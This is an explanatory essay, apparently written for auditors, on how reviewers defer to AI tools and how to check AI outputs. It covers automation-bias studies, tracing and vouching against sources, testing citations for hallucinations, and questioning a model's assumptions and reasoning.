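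*Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022), a working paper from Tilburg, found that auditors who relied on work by automated tools were less sceptical of it than auditors who relied on the same work by a member of the audit team. Peters had predicted this on the theory that auditors treat the tool's output as a replacement for vigilant searching. He also tested whether the reduced scepticism carried over into the next task and found no evidence that it did. An auditor who skims an automated lease review may therefore read the bank letters that follow as carefully as usual, although the result does not rule out a carry-over.

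### When the machine seems to know better

A reviewer can also check an output carefully, notice that it conflicts with her own view, and still defer to it. Making her check for longer would not help. The sign of this deference is that people abandon answers they have already reached. If they defer because the adviser is a machine, they should also defer to it more readily than to a person giving the same advice.

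*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a design that can show both. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They saw the aircraft for seven or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then usually received advice from what they were told was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, and described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

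In the five easier rounds, where people could confirm the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages apparently include rounds in which the AI was right, where nobody could have made this error. In rounds with wrong AI advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Most people in both groups resisted the wrong advice, a far better result than the radiologists'. Having to answer first and the simplicity of the task may both have helped them.

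The label "AI" made little difference, as both groups changed their answers almost as often for the human analyst as for the algorithm. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary habit of deferring to a confident adviser.

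Peters's auditors, by contrast, did treat automated work differently. This may be because they were comparing a tool with a team member, while the doctors were comparing it with an expert. People may rate a machine about as highly as an expert and more highly than a colleague, but none of these experiments tested all three. A machine's involvement can also lower an adviser's standing, as when the experienced Dutch auditors discounted a specialist for using AI.

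Opinions of AI don't predict deference in any simple way either. The cadets had a lower error rate than the public and were more sceptical of AI, but trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers analysed group membership and individual opinions together. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the public agreement led by 27 points.

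Language models may strengthen deference in a way that these experiments could not measure, because an aircraft label or a mammogram rating contains no prose that could persuade a reviewer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that users mistake a model's fluency for reliability, and that its tendency to agree with them discourages further questions. Sánchez considers the point about fluency plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

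### When checking is hard

Reviewers may also accept an output because checking it would take too much time or knowledge. If so, acceptance should rise as checking gets harder, even if their opinion of the tool stays the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports research in which users deferred more as outputs became harder to corroborate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this happens because people fall back on the model's answer when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

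Sánchez contrasts two kinds of task. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written out in prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching it, so a doctor who could check it reliably would hardly need it. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits the greenhouse-gas experiment, in which people did worst on errors they could catch only by applying the reporting rules. But those errors differed from the others in more than the effort of checking. A cleaner test would use one planted error and vary only the effort of checking it. For instance, half the auditors could get a summary with page references to the minutes, and the other half the same summary without them.

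The difficulty of checking doesn't fully explain why reviewers accept wrong outputs. Ibrahim and colleagues mention the American lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, so presumably they did not think they needed to check.

In the copilot study, doctors' accuracy was 44 points higher with the copilot in the hardest quarter of cases, but 8 points lower in the easiest quarter, where they should have been best able to judge its suggestions. Wrong suggestions may have led them to reject right answers, but chance probably accounts for part of the pattern. Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if the unaided doctors in the same study had got it right, so some cases counted as easy only because those doctors were lucky, and there was no reason to expect the aided doctors to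 be lucky on the same cases.

### Why rare errors may be missed more often

Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as checking luggage X-rays for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target.

Wanting stronger signs is partly reasonable, as the doubt threshold from signal detection theory makes clear. Suppose a share p of outputs is wrong, and a missed error does k times as much harm as a needless challenge. A reviewer with sensitivity d′ then does the least total harm by setting her threshold at

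c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. As errors become rarer, p falls and the best threshold rises. The table gives the share of errors that a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.5 would catch if she followed this rule exactly.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Caught if both mistakes are equally bad | Caught if a missed error is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 99% |
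| 10% | 24% | 79% |
| 2% | 3% | 38% |

The reviewer is equally skilled and attentive in every row. If her firm replaces a tool that errs once in ten outputs with one that errs once in fifty, the share of errors she catches falls from 79% to 38%, even though she treats a missed error as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The new tool is still an improvement, because about 1.2 errors per hundred outputs get past her instead of 2.1. If she also begins to read less closely, her sensitivity will fall and she will catch an even smaller share.

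Whether the effect holds for AI outputs is largely an open question. To test this, researchers would have to give similar reviewers the same kind of errors at different rates and count how many they caught. The experiments above used high error rates instead, because studying rare errors is expensive. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, in half of the cases given to the doctors who received flawed advice, and in about half of the aircraft rounds with advice.

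The closest evidence comes from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote. It found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The low-prevalence effect would predict this, but steady accuracy is not the same as rare errors, and the review predates today's language models. The finding also fits both drifting attention and deference, since a long run of correct outputs gives people reason to check less closely and to trust the automation more.

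*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI tool's error rate affects people's willingness to use it. The researchers showed 577 American adults a tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, whereas someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as errors rose, but by much less than the tool's record warranted. Participants had to write their own prompts, so the demonstration was not a perfect guide. The bids also do not show how closely participants would have checked a diagram.

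If the low-prevalence effect applies, the planted-error experiments understate the share of errors that reviewers miss at work, where wrong outputs are usually rarer. But real consequences might make reviewers more careful, so that they miss fewer errors.

### What training and expertise protect against

Experience helps reviewers avoid commission errors. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also much more likely to follow a suggestion that exaggerated how suspicious a mammogram looked. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Experts probably have firmer views of their own to weigh against the suggestion. Even so, the very experienced group gave a wrong rating more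 than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Evidence about training is weaker. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course did not make them immune, but it may have helped. As Sánchez points out, no untrained doctors took part, so the trial cannot show whether they would have lost 14 points or 30.

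Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain the cadets' results. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to defend their first answer. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at recognising aircraft may not fully explain it, but this is only weak evidence that the training does.

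The same study offers only shaky evidence that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them readier to take right advice. They counted correct advice as rejected if the person did not switch their answer to match it. They say they included only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are about what they would get by counting every easy round with AI advice. The figures therefore seem to include many people who were already right and had nothing to change.

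Expertise seems to protect least against omission errors. The ten breast-screening readers were professionals. Working without the AI, the typical reader found most of the cancers that it missed, but overlooked most of them when the AI's prompts were on the screen.

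## How to search an output for errors

Careful reading mostly finds errors that are visible in the output itself, such as two inconsistent figures. To find other errors, a reviewer has to compare the output with something outside it. She rarely has time to compare all of it, so she needs to decide what to look for before she starts.

The FRC wants reviewers to check whether an output is appropriate for its use, complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what they know about the company. It leaves most of the method to their judgement. A workable order is to decide what the output is for, split it into claims, rank them, test them, record the results and reach a verdict.

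### From purpose to verdict

An output's purpose determines which errors matter. If the auditor is using the summary of the board minutes to help decide which parts of the accounts are risky, omitting a lawsuit could misdirect the whole audit, while a wrong start date for the new finance director hardly matters. If she were drafting an announcement of his appointment, the date would matter most.

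She then splits the output into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "In June the board approved a £40 million loan to build the warehouse" contains at least four: that the board approved a loan, that it did so in June, how much the loan was for and what it was for. A reviewer who checks the sentence as a whole may find the loan in the June minutes and mark the sentence correct without noticing that the amount there is £4 million. Researchers use the same technique to measure chatbots' accuracy. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split each answer into single claims and compared every claim with the web pages the chatbot had cited or retrieved.

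Which claims to test first depends on how much harm an error would do and how often claims of that kind are wrong. A one-in-fifty chance of misstating the loan may deserve attention before a one-in-five chance of misspelling a director's name. In *AI Output*, a blog post for internal auditors, Hom (2026) singles out sources, quotations and page numbers, which a model may invent, and totals, percentages and date arithmetic, which it may get wrong. This ranking covers only what is in the output, so the reviewer has to add "what is missing?" to the list herself.

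Her record of the tests should include the claims she did not check. Otherwise a colleague cannot tell a claim that passed from one that nobody checked. In the FRC's board-minutes example, the auditor also notes on the audit file that she used the tool and how its output affected her further work and conclusions.

She can then accept the output, correct it, reject it or escalate it. Correcting it makes sense if the error is isolated. Rejecting it makes more sense if the tool seems to have misunderstood the task, or if repairs would take longer than starting again. She should escalate if she lacks the knowledge or documents to settle the question. If she finds an invented item, she should test more of the output before deciding, because the same fault may have caused other errors.

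A corrected output needs checking again, particularly if an AI system made the corrections. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) examines how research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, revise their own drafts. After revision, reports by OpenAI's agent had on average 7.0 fewer supported claims and 11.2 fewer citations. Someone who asks for one fix should therefore compare the whole new version with the old one.

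Each kind of deficiency needs a different test, and every test misses some problems. The table doesn't cover faulty reasoning, which comparing the output with its source often won't reveal.

| What may be wrong | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Look for each statement in the source | Anything the output left out |
| Omission | Read the source afresh, list what matters and look for it in the output | Anything missing from the source too |
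| Distortion | Compare wording and emphasis with the source | A slant in the source itself |
| Inconsistency | Compare the parts of the output with each other and with earlier outputs | An error that appears everywhere |
| Wrong figure | Recompute it from the source data | Errors in that data |

### Vouching and tracing

Auditors test accounts in two directions. Vouching starts from an entry in the accounts and looks for the document behind it, such as the delivery note for a recorded sale. Tracing starts from the delivery note and looks for the entry. An auditor vouches to find sales that never happened, and traces to find sales that nobody recorded. (In everyday speech people "trace" a statement back to its source, but in auditing that is vouching.)

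The same two tests work on a summary. Suppose the minutes contain 12 matters relevant to the audit and the summary makes ten points. Nine are sound, and each covers a different matter. The tenth reports a dividend that the board never discussed. If the auditor vouches all ten points, she finds passages in the minutes for nine and nothing for the dividend, so she deletes it. Every point in the summary is now true, but three of the 12 relevant matters are still missing, including the lawsuit.

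To find the omissions, she has to trace each of the 12 matters in the minutes to the summary, where she finds nine. Tracing alone would have revealed the three omissions but not the invented dividend, since nothing in the minutes would have led her to it. Comparing the totals is no substitute for either test. With 12 matters in the minutes and ten points in the summary, she would conclude that two matters were missing instead of three, because the invented point makes up for one of the omissions in the count.

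Those numbers are invented, but the auditor in the FRC's example of a hypothetical firm must also check in both directions. The firm's tool divides the minutes into segments with fixed identifiers and cites the segments behind each point, so vouching is quick. To reduce the risk of omissions, the tool summarises each meeting separately, then looks for themes across the whole period and combines the results. The firm also prompts the model to follow the headings in the minutes and to include a matter if in doubt. The auditor must still read the minutes herself to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. She looks more closely at the cited passages when a point conflicts with her understanding of the company or affects her assessment of risk. The firm considered replacing this reading with a more complex system, but it doubted that current models would perform consistently enough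 and judged that having a person read the minutes was more efficient.

The segment identifiers could also help with tracing, because a list of the segments that no point cites would show the auditor where to look first for omissions. She would still have to read the rest, because the summary may mention only one of two matters in a segment.

A process can easily test in only one direction. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool scores sales contracts for the risk that the company has misstated its revenue, and auditors examine the contracts with high scores. This lets them find contracts that scored too high, but not risky ones that scored too low. The hypothetical firm relies mainly on earlier testing of the tool to prevent such low scores, and tells auditors to stay alert for signs that the contracts they don't examine are riskier than expected. The auditors could also read a few low-scoring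 contracts, which would be tracing on a small scale.

Tracing an output to its source won't reveal errors or gaps in the source itself. If nobody gave the tool the March minutes, an auditor who reads the same incomplete file will miss the lawsuit too, so she should first check the meeting dates against the board's calendar. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a chatbot that draws on a food science database. The chatbot may misstate the facts it retrieved or retrieve the wrong ones, or the database may be wrong or incomplete. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. A table beside the answer shows that the software recognised "gout" as something to look up, but it has no row for spinach. The user will notice the omission only if she compares the table with her question.

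Lee and colleagues then watched six people with food-science experience use a system designed to make such gaps easier to see. Participants used their own knowledge to recognise that the database was incomplete, but they could not verify a fact that was missing from both the retrieved material and their own knowledge. The auditor has the same problem if the minutes never mention the lawsuit and she has not heard of it, which is one reason auditors also question a company's lawyers.

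### Wording, consistency and figures

To find a distortion, the auditor compares the wording of a point in the summary with the passage it came from. A summary can easily drop small qualifications, so that "the board approved the loan subject to the bank's consent" becomes "the board approved the loan", or "management believes the claim is weak" becomes "the claim is weak". The auditor checks emphasis separately, because every sentence can be accurate while the proportions are wrong. If the directors discussed the loan at five meetings and the office move at one, a summary that gives each a single line misrepresents how much attention each received.

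Looking for inconsistencies takes little effort because the reviewer can begin without the source. The most useful things to compare are names, dates and amounts that appear more than once, and totals that should equal the sum of their parts. A conflict shows that at least one version is wrong, but the reviewer has to check the source to find out which. Agreement is only weak evidence that the output is correct, since a model that misreads £4 million as £40 million may repeat the mistake on every page.

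Reviewers need to recompute figures from the source data. Suppose a tool reports that revenue grew by 20%, from £50 million to £60 million. The arithmetic is right, but if last year's revenue was really £55 million, growth was only 9%. A reviewer will find the error only by checking last year's accounts.

The fact that the tool's code runs without crashing is only weak evidence that its results are correct. *CausalVerify* (2026) reports a test of language models on causal analysis, which estimates how much one thing affects another. Of the analyses that ran, 15.5% failed to reproduce an estimate that the researchers had fixed in advance.

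### Two tests for every citation

A cited source may not exist, or it may exist but not support the claim. Checking that it exists is quick, but a working link is not enough. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models gave the correct title of a real paper with another paper's identifier. In one case, the title of a cardiovascular study appeared with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same work.

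Topaz and colleagues asked the models to supply the missing reference in each of 69 biomedical passages, without web search. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses cited a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest fully correct rate of any model from any year, at 54.6%. Even when the models identified a real paper and gave a working identifier, they got the author list right only about half the time. Otherwise, they typically named the first author correctly and invented the others.

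How often a model invents references depends on how often it answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, inventing references in 10.2% of all its responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. It invented 21.3% of the references it did supply.

Progress is hard to judge from these figures. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The 2026 models appear to do worse than GPT-4, but the tasks differ. The earlier models wrote short literature reviews and could choose what to cite, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for one particular missing reference. In 50 of their 69 passages, the reference in the published paper was itself fabricated, so a suitable real one may have been hard to find.

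Models with access to search invent fewer sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no record in a web archive, so the pages had probably never existed. The two research agents did worse as a group than the ordinary chatbots with search, but this was because Google's agent invented 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%.

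Rao and colleagues also gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them correct their own answers. They report that GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. This conflicts with their report that 1.8% of its final links were invented, because they define invented links as a subset of dead ones. The 0.6% apparently covers only links to pages that once existed. The improvement is large either way, but a link checker cannot check whether a page supports the claim.

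Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, applied both tests to 4,863 citations from three openly available models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which could search biomedical databases while answering. Only 0.7% of the identifiers were invented. But when Jeong had GLM-5.1 compare the real sources with the claims, including its own, it judged that 15.9% of these sources did not support the claims. One answer gave a figure for the effectiveness of a Covid vaccine and cited a real article about eye medicine. On these numbers, a reviewer who tested only for existence would find about one in twenty of the bad citations. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the sources in a list of 20 real ones support their claims is about 3%.

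The 15.9% is uncertain because it depends on who judges the citations. Claude Opus 4.7, whose own citations were not being tested, put the rate at 10.6%, which would raise the chance of a clean list of 20 to 11%. A preliminary check by people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the models did. But GLM-5.1 classed a further 46.7% of the citations as only partly supporting their claims, and a strict reviewer might reject many of those as distortions.

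How a checker works also affects how many errors it reports. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that reading only the beginning of a cited passage can make the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. The researchers also set an automatic checker to catch 90% of unsupported claims in easy examples, which paired each claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. It caught only 37% of harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. A firm that buys such a checker should test it on real mistakes from its own work.

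A claim can be true even if its citation fails. The vaccine figure was roughly correct, and the answer named the right trial in its text. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* likewise found support for some claims in pages other than the ones cited. A failed citation is a reason to look for another source before deleting the claim.

### How people check in practice

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Three of the five authors work at Google, which makes generative AI tools. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing results with other sources. Others may do this without mentioning it, but people may also claim to check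 more than they do.

Many respondents checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes, or because other people would rely on the result. Those who did not check said their tasks were unimportant, they trusted the tool, or checking defeated the purpose of using it. Some had checked at first but stopped as their trust grew, which left them little chance of learning if it was misplaced.

Another 11% said they checked a result when it looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this is risky, because people will skip verification when the only errors in the output are hard to spot.

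*Vibe Analysis* (2026) studied 18 people who make charts and other data visualisations. Eight said they looked for visible errors in a model's work. Five made spot checks, and five compared simple statistics, such as the minimum and maximum, with the source data. Only three mentioned checking against the raw data, and another three asked the same model or a different one to check.

Simple statistics can be a quick form of tracing if the analyst chooses the right ones. Suppose a tool silently drops 50 rows from a table of 1,000. The minimum and maximum will probably stay the same, but the row count will change, and the total usually will too. Auditors use such counts and totals, which they call control totals, to confirm that nothing went missing when data moved between systems.

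People also tend to check what they know how to read. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts who verified AI-generated data analyses. Those comfortable with code examined the code. Others preferred explanations in plain language, or returned to the original data when unsure how the tool had reached an intermediate result. Going back to the data is better than relying on explanations, because the same paper cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

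### Whether checklists help

A checklist could keep a reviewer from checking only what looks suspicious, since she would run each test on it even when nothing seems wrong. It could also narrow her attention to the items on the list. Some evidence supports each possibility, but it is indirect.

Jeong used checklists to grade answers to open research questions. For each question, a model wrote five to eight criteria in advance, such as a fact the answer must mention or a claim it must avoid. With these checklists, the correlation between different AI judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82. This consistency is useful to a firm whose reviewers apply different standards, but the judges may not have found more errors, because two judges with the same list can both miss whatever is not on it.

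People may also fail to apply criteria that are in front of them. Participants in the greenhouse-gas experiment often failed to apply the rules on the screen, though they might have done better if they had been required to tick off each one.

The breast-screening study gives some support to the fear that checklists narrow attention. The AI's prompts may have drawn readers' eyes away from the cancers it had missed, although prompts that mark places on an image are not a checklist. A direct test would have reviewers check the same outputs, some reviewers with a checklist and some without, after planting some errors that the list covers and some that it does not. If checklists narrow attention, reviewers with one will catch more of the listed errors and fewer of the others than reviewers without one.

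Until the matter is settled, it seems sensible to end a checklist with an open reading of the source. The checklist can also help reveal omissions if it describes what the output should contain. For example, an auditor who expects board minutes to cover litigation, borrowing, dividends and changes of director can write down those headings before she opens the summary. If she then finds nothing in the summary to enter under "litigation", she goes back to the minutes.

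She should be wary of adding the items up, though. Jeong scores an answer as

score = Σ(w × v) / Σw

where w is the weight of a criterion, from 1 to 3, and v is 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not. An answer passes at 0.5. Jeong chose that cut-off as a convention for comparing models, but it would be dangerous in a review. If the lawsuit has a weight of 3 and four minor items have a weight of 1 each, a summary that omits the lawsuit and gets everything else right scores 4/7, or 0.57, and passes.

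## How to question assumptions and test reasoning

An output can be wrong even if every fact in it is right. Suppose an auditor asks an AI tool how many subscribers a video service will have in a year. The company's records show 1,000 subscribers and a churn rate (the share who cancel) of 3%. The tool treats the 3% as a yearly rate and forecasts 970 subscribers. But the rate is monthly, so after twelve months 1,000 × 0.97¹², or about 694, would remain.

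Recalculating the forecast won't reveal the mistake, because 97% of 1,000 is 970. Checking its figures against the records won't reveal it either, because the records do contain 1,000 and 3%. The auditor has to ask what assumption is behind the 3%, and then find out which period that figure covers.

### Method, assumptions and data

Auditors have a standard for this kind of work, ISA 540, which covers accounting estimates, amounts that nobody can measure exactly, such as expected bad debts. The Irish regulator's version, IAASA's *ISA 540* (2023), describes making an estimate as applying a method using assumptions and data.

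According to the Malta Institute of Accountants' *ISA 540 Revised auditing accounting estimates and disclosures* (2020), the auditor asks whether the method behind an accounting estimate is appropriate, whether any change from last year's method makes sense and whether the calculations are correct. She asks whether the significant assumptions are appropriate and consistent, and why management chose them. Under ISA 540, she also asks whether the data are reliable and whether management has interpreted them correctly.

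In the subscriber forecast, the data are the 1,000 and the 3%, the method is to multiply subscribers by the share who stay, and the assumption is that 3% is a yearly rate. Recalculation tests only the arithmetic within the method. (One could equally say that the tool misinterpreted its data. It matters little which heading the question comes under, as long as somebody asks it.)

The method can also be at fault. The FRC gives the example of a tool that compares each of a company's controls with set criteria and combines the results into a rating of the whole system. The prompt leaves out weaknesses that the controls share, so the overall rating may be too favourable even if each control is rated correctly. Suppose three controls each miss 10% of errors. If they fail independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they all rely on the same badly kept customer list, they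 may all miss the same errors, and one in ten could get through.

The FRC warns that faulty reasoning can lead an AI agent to design a programme of work that won't achieve its goal. The agent may then carry out every step of that plan correctly, so a reviewer should read the plan before checking the results.

The FRC also counts overconfident conclusions as faulty reasoning. A forecast of "970, if churn is 3% a year" would have shown the auditor which assumption to check, even though it would have been no more accurate.

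### Who may challenge a model

Banks have long used quantitative models to value investments and measure risk, and American regulators call the questioning of these models "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Under the guidance, a model's validators generally had no part in developing or using it and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation if someone independent reviewed their work critically.

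The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, but challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. It no longer lists incentives, although the regulators still warn of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. They also consider the rigour of a review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. Banks do not have to follow the guidance, which the regulators expect to be most relevant to those with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators can still act against a bank if it manages its models so poorly that unsafe practices result.

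The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, describes them as novel and rapidly evolving, and promises a request for information on how banks use AI. The regulators also exclude simple arithmetic, so the subscriber forecast would be out of scope for that reason too.

In November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls by the Trump administration's term, "Super Intelligence". According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, a human reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt the system's actions. Just clicking a button to approve them may not count as meaningful oversight. This framework isn't binding either.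 The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

The OCC's four requirements fit the auditor's case. She can challenge the 970 more easily if she knows that subscription businesses often quote churn by the month. She also needs access to the company's records, time to look through them and the authority to send the forecast back.

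### Testing an assumption

The auditor can begin by listing everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow, including unstated assumptions. For the service to have 970 subscribers in a year, the 3% must be a yearly rate and must not change. All 1,000 people must be paying customers, and nobody new can join.

She also needs to question the assumptions in her own prompt. If she typed "forecast subscribers a year from now at 3% churn", she didn't specify the period for the churn rate, so the tool had to fill it in. She also assumed the company's subscriber count was right.

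The next step is to change one premise at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the company's bank can call in a loan if subscribers fall below 900, and the auditor wants to know whether that is likely.

| What she changes | Subscribers after a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 970 |
| Churn is 5% a year | 950 |
| 60 of the 1,000 are on free trials and will never pay | 912 |
| Churn is 3% a month | 694 |

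Only the last change takes the forecast below 900 by itself, so she should confirm the period first. But small changes can also put the loan at risk when combined. With both 5% yearly churn and 60 free trials, the service would have 893 subscribers, although neither change alone would take it below 900.

An extreme case can expose a bad assumption even if the reviewer has no better figure. If 3% of subscribers left each year, the service would still have 737 of its 1,000 subscribers after ten years. At that constant rate, the average stay is one divided by 3%, or about 33 years. Few people keep a video subscription that long. If 3% left each month, the average stay would be about 33 months, which is much easier to believe.

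She has to choose the extreme carefully. Setting churn to 0% and then to 100% should produce forecasts of 1,000 and zero. This test would reveal a broken formula but not the use of the wrong period, because the yearly and monthly versions both pass.

When an output explains a past event, the reviewer should look for the best rival explanation. Suppose the tool reports that cancellations fell by a fifth after the company redesigned its app, and attributes the fall to customers liking the new design. Perhaps the company also moved half its customers to annual contracts that month, so fewer of them were free to leave. The reviewer then needs a fact that would fit only one of the two explanations. Customers who stayed on monthly contracts should be cancelling less often if the redesign worked, but at about the same rate as before if the contracts explain the fall.

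### Considering the opposite

A reviewer may apply these tests only to conclusions she dislikes. An auditor who hopes the company keeps its loan will probably examine a forecast of 694 much harder than one of 970.

In earlier research, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and came away with more extreme views. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested a remedy for this on students who held opposing views on the death penalty and read about two such studies. The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

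In one experiment, telling students to be unbiased made little difference. Students who considered the opposite no longer favoured the study that supported their views, and those views did not become more extreme. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than asking people to be fair.

The auditor can ask herself what she would have checked if the tool had forecast 694 from the same records. She would presumably have started with the 3%. But the students were correcting a bias towards their own opinions, not looking for a planted mistake, so a reviewer with no preference about the answer may gain less from the exercise.

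### What the model's explanation is worth

The auditor could also ask the tool to explain its forecast. An explanation that included the words "since 3% of subscribers cancel each year" would reveal the assumption. It is less clear whether explanations help people reject wrong answers.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. A control group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

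Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors to identify and correct the model's errors, but their results do not fit this conclusion well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output.

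Most of the gain must then have come from something else. Better advice probably explains part of it, since the model got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not. That extra case could account for up to five of the 7.2 points. The radiologists may also have accepted right answers more readily when they came with reasons. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right. But it had no significant advantage in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues note, though, that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice made more difference.

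When the first of the five listed diagnoses was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their own answer 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not, even though the list also showed four alternatives that might have encouraged doubt. They may have felt that the model had already considered those alternatives. However, the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step diagnosis in only four, so the two formats did not fail on the same set of patients. The radiologists might also have reached some of the wrong diagnoses on their own. Even so, it seems safer for a reviewer to think of her own explanation before reading the model's.

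Evidence may be more useful than explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Each person saw eight claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the system's uncertainty. The rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for how certain the system was. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

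Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the verdict was right or wrong and whatever explanation they saw. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the evidence. If that trust was misplaced, the people who most needed the evidence were the least likely to use it.

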